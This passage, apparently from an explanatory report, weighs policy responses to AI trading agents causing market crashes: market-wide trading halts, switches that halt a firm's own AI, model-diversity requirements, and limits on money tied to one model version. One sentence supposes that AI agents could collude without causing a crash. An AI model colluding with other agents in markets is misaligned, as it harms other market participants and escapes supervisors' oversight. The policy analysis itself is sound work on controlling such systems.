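The Bank and its partners are also studying whether to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a crash, the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* reports. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* describes a narrower measure, a switch that a firm could use to halt its own AI.

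A market-wide halt is based on the assumption that prices have fallen too far and that buyers will come if they have time. That was true of the pause in May 2010, but in October 1987 portfolio insurers started selling again when futures trading resumed. AI agents could also resume selling after a halt if their estimates were still wrong, since a model with a trained bias will not correct it in half an hour. A halt would be more useful against a false headline that people can disprove during the pause.

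Switching off only the AI agents is riskier if they are buying during the fall, because it removes buyers from the market. In the earlier example, agents that knew the drift did buy during the fall. Supervisors would need to know whether the agents were buying or selling before stopping them, and a switch that works within seconds leaves little time to find out. Neither kind of halt would address agents that collude without causing a crash.

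### Model diversity

Requiring firms to use different models would help only if common training is the problem. Breeden mentions work by a group of officials and firms on the risks of relying on a few model suppliers, but does not propose such a requirement. The case for requiring different models is currently weak. Ross and colleagues found no clear sign that models from the same company behave more alike than models from different companies, and spreading agents across ten providers did not reduce the tail loss in Kohli's simulation.

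A limit on how much money can depend on one version of a model would be better justified, because identical copies share any trained bias and a supplier can update them all at once. Supervisors could enforce such a limit only if firms reported which version they use and how much money depends on it. Those reports would also show how much money AI agents control, a figure that is currently missing.
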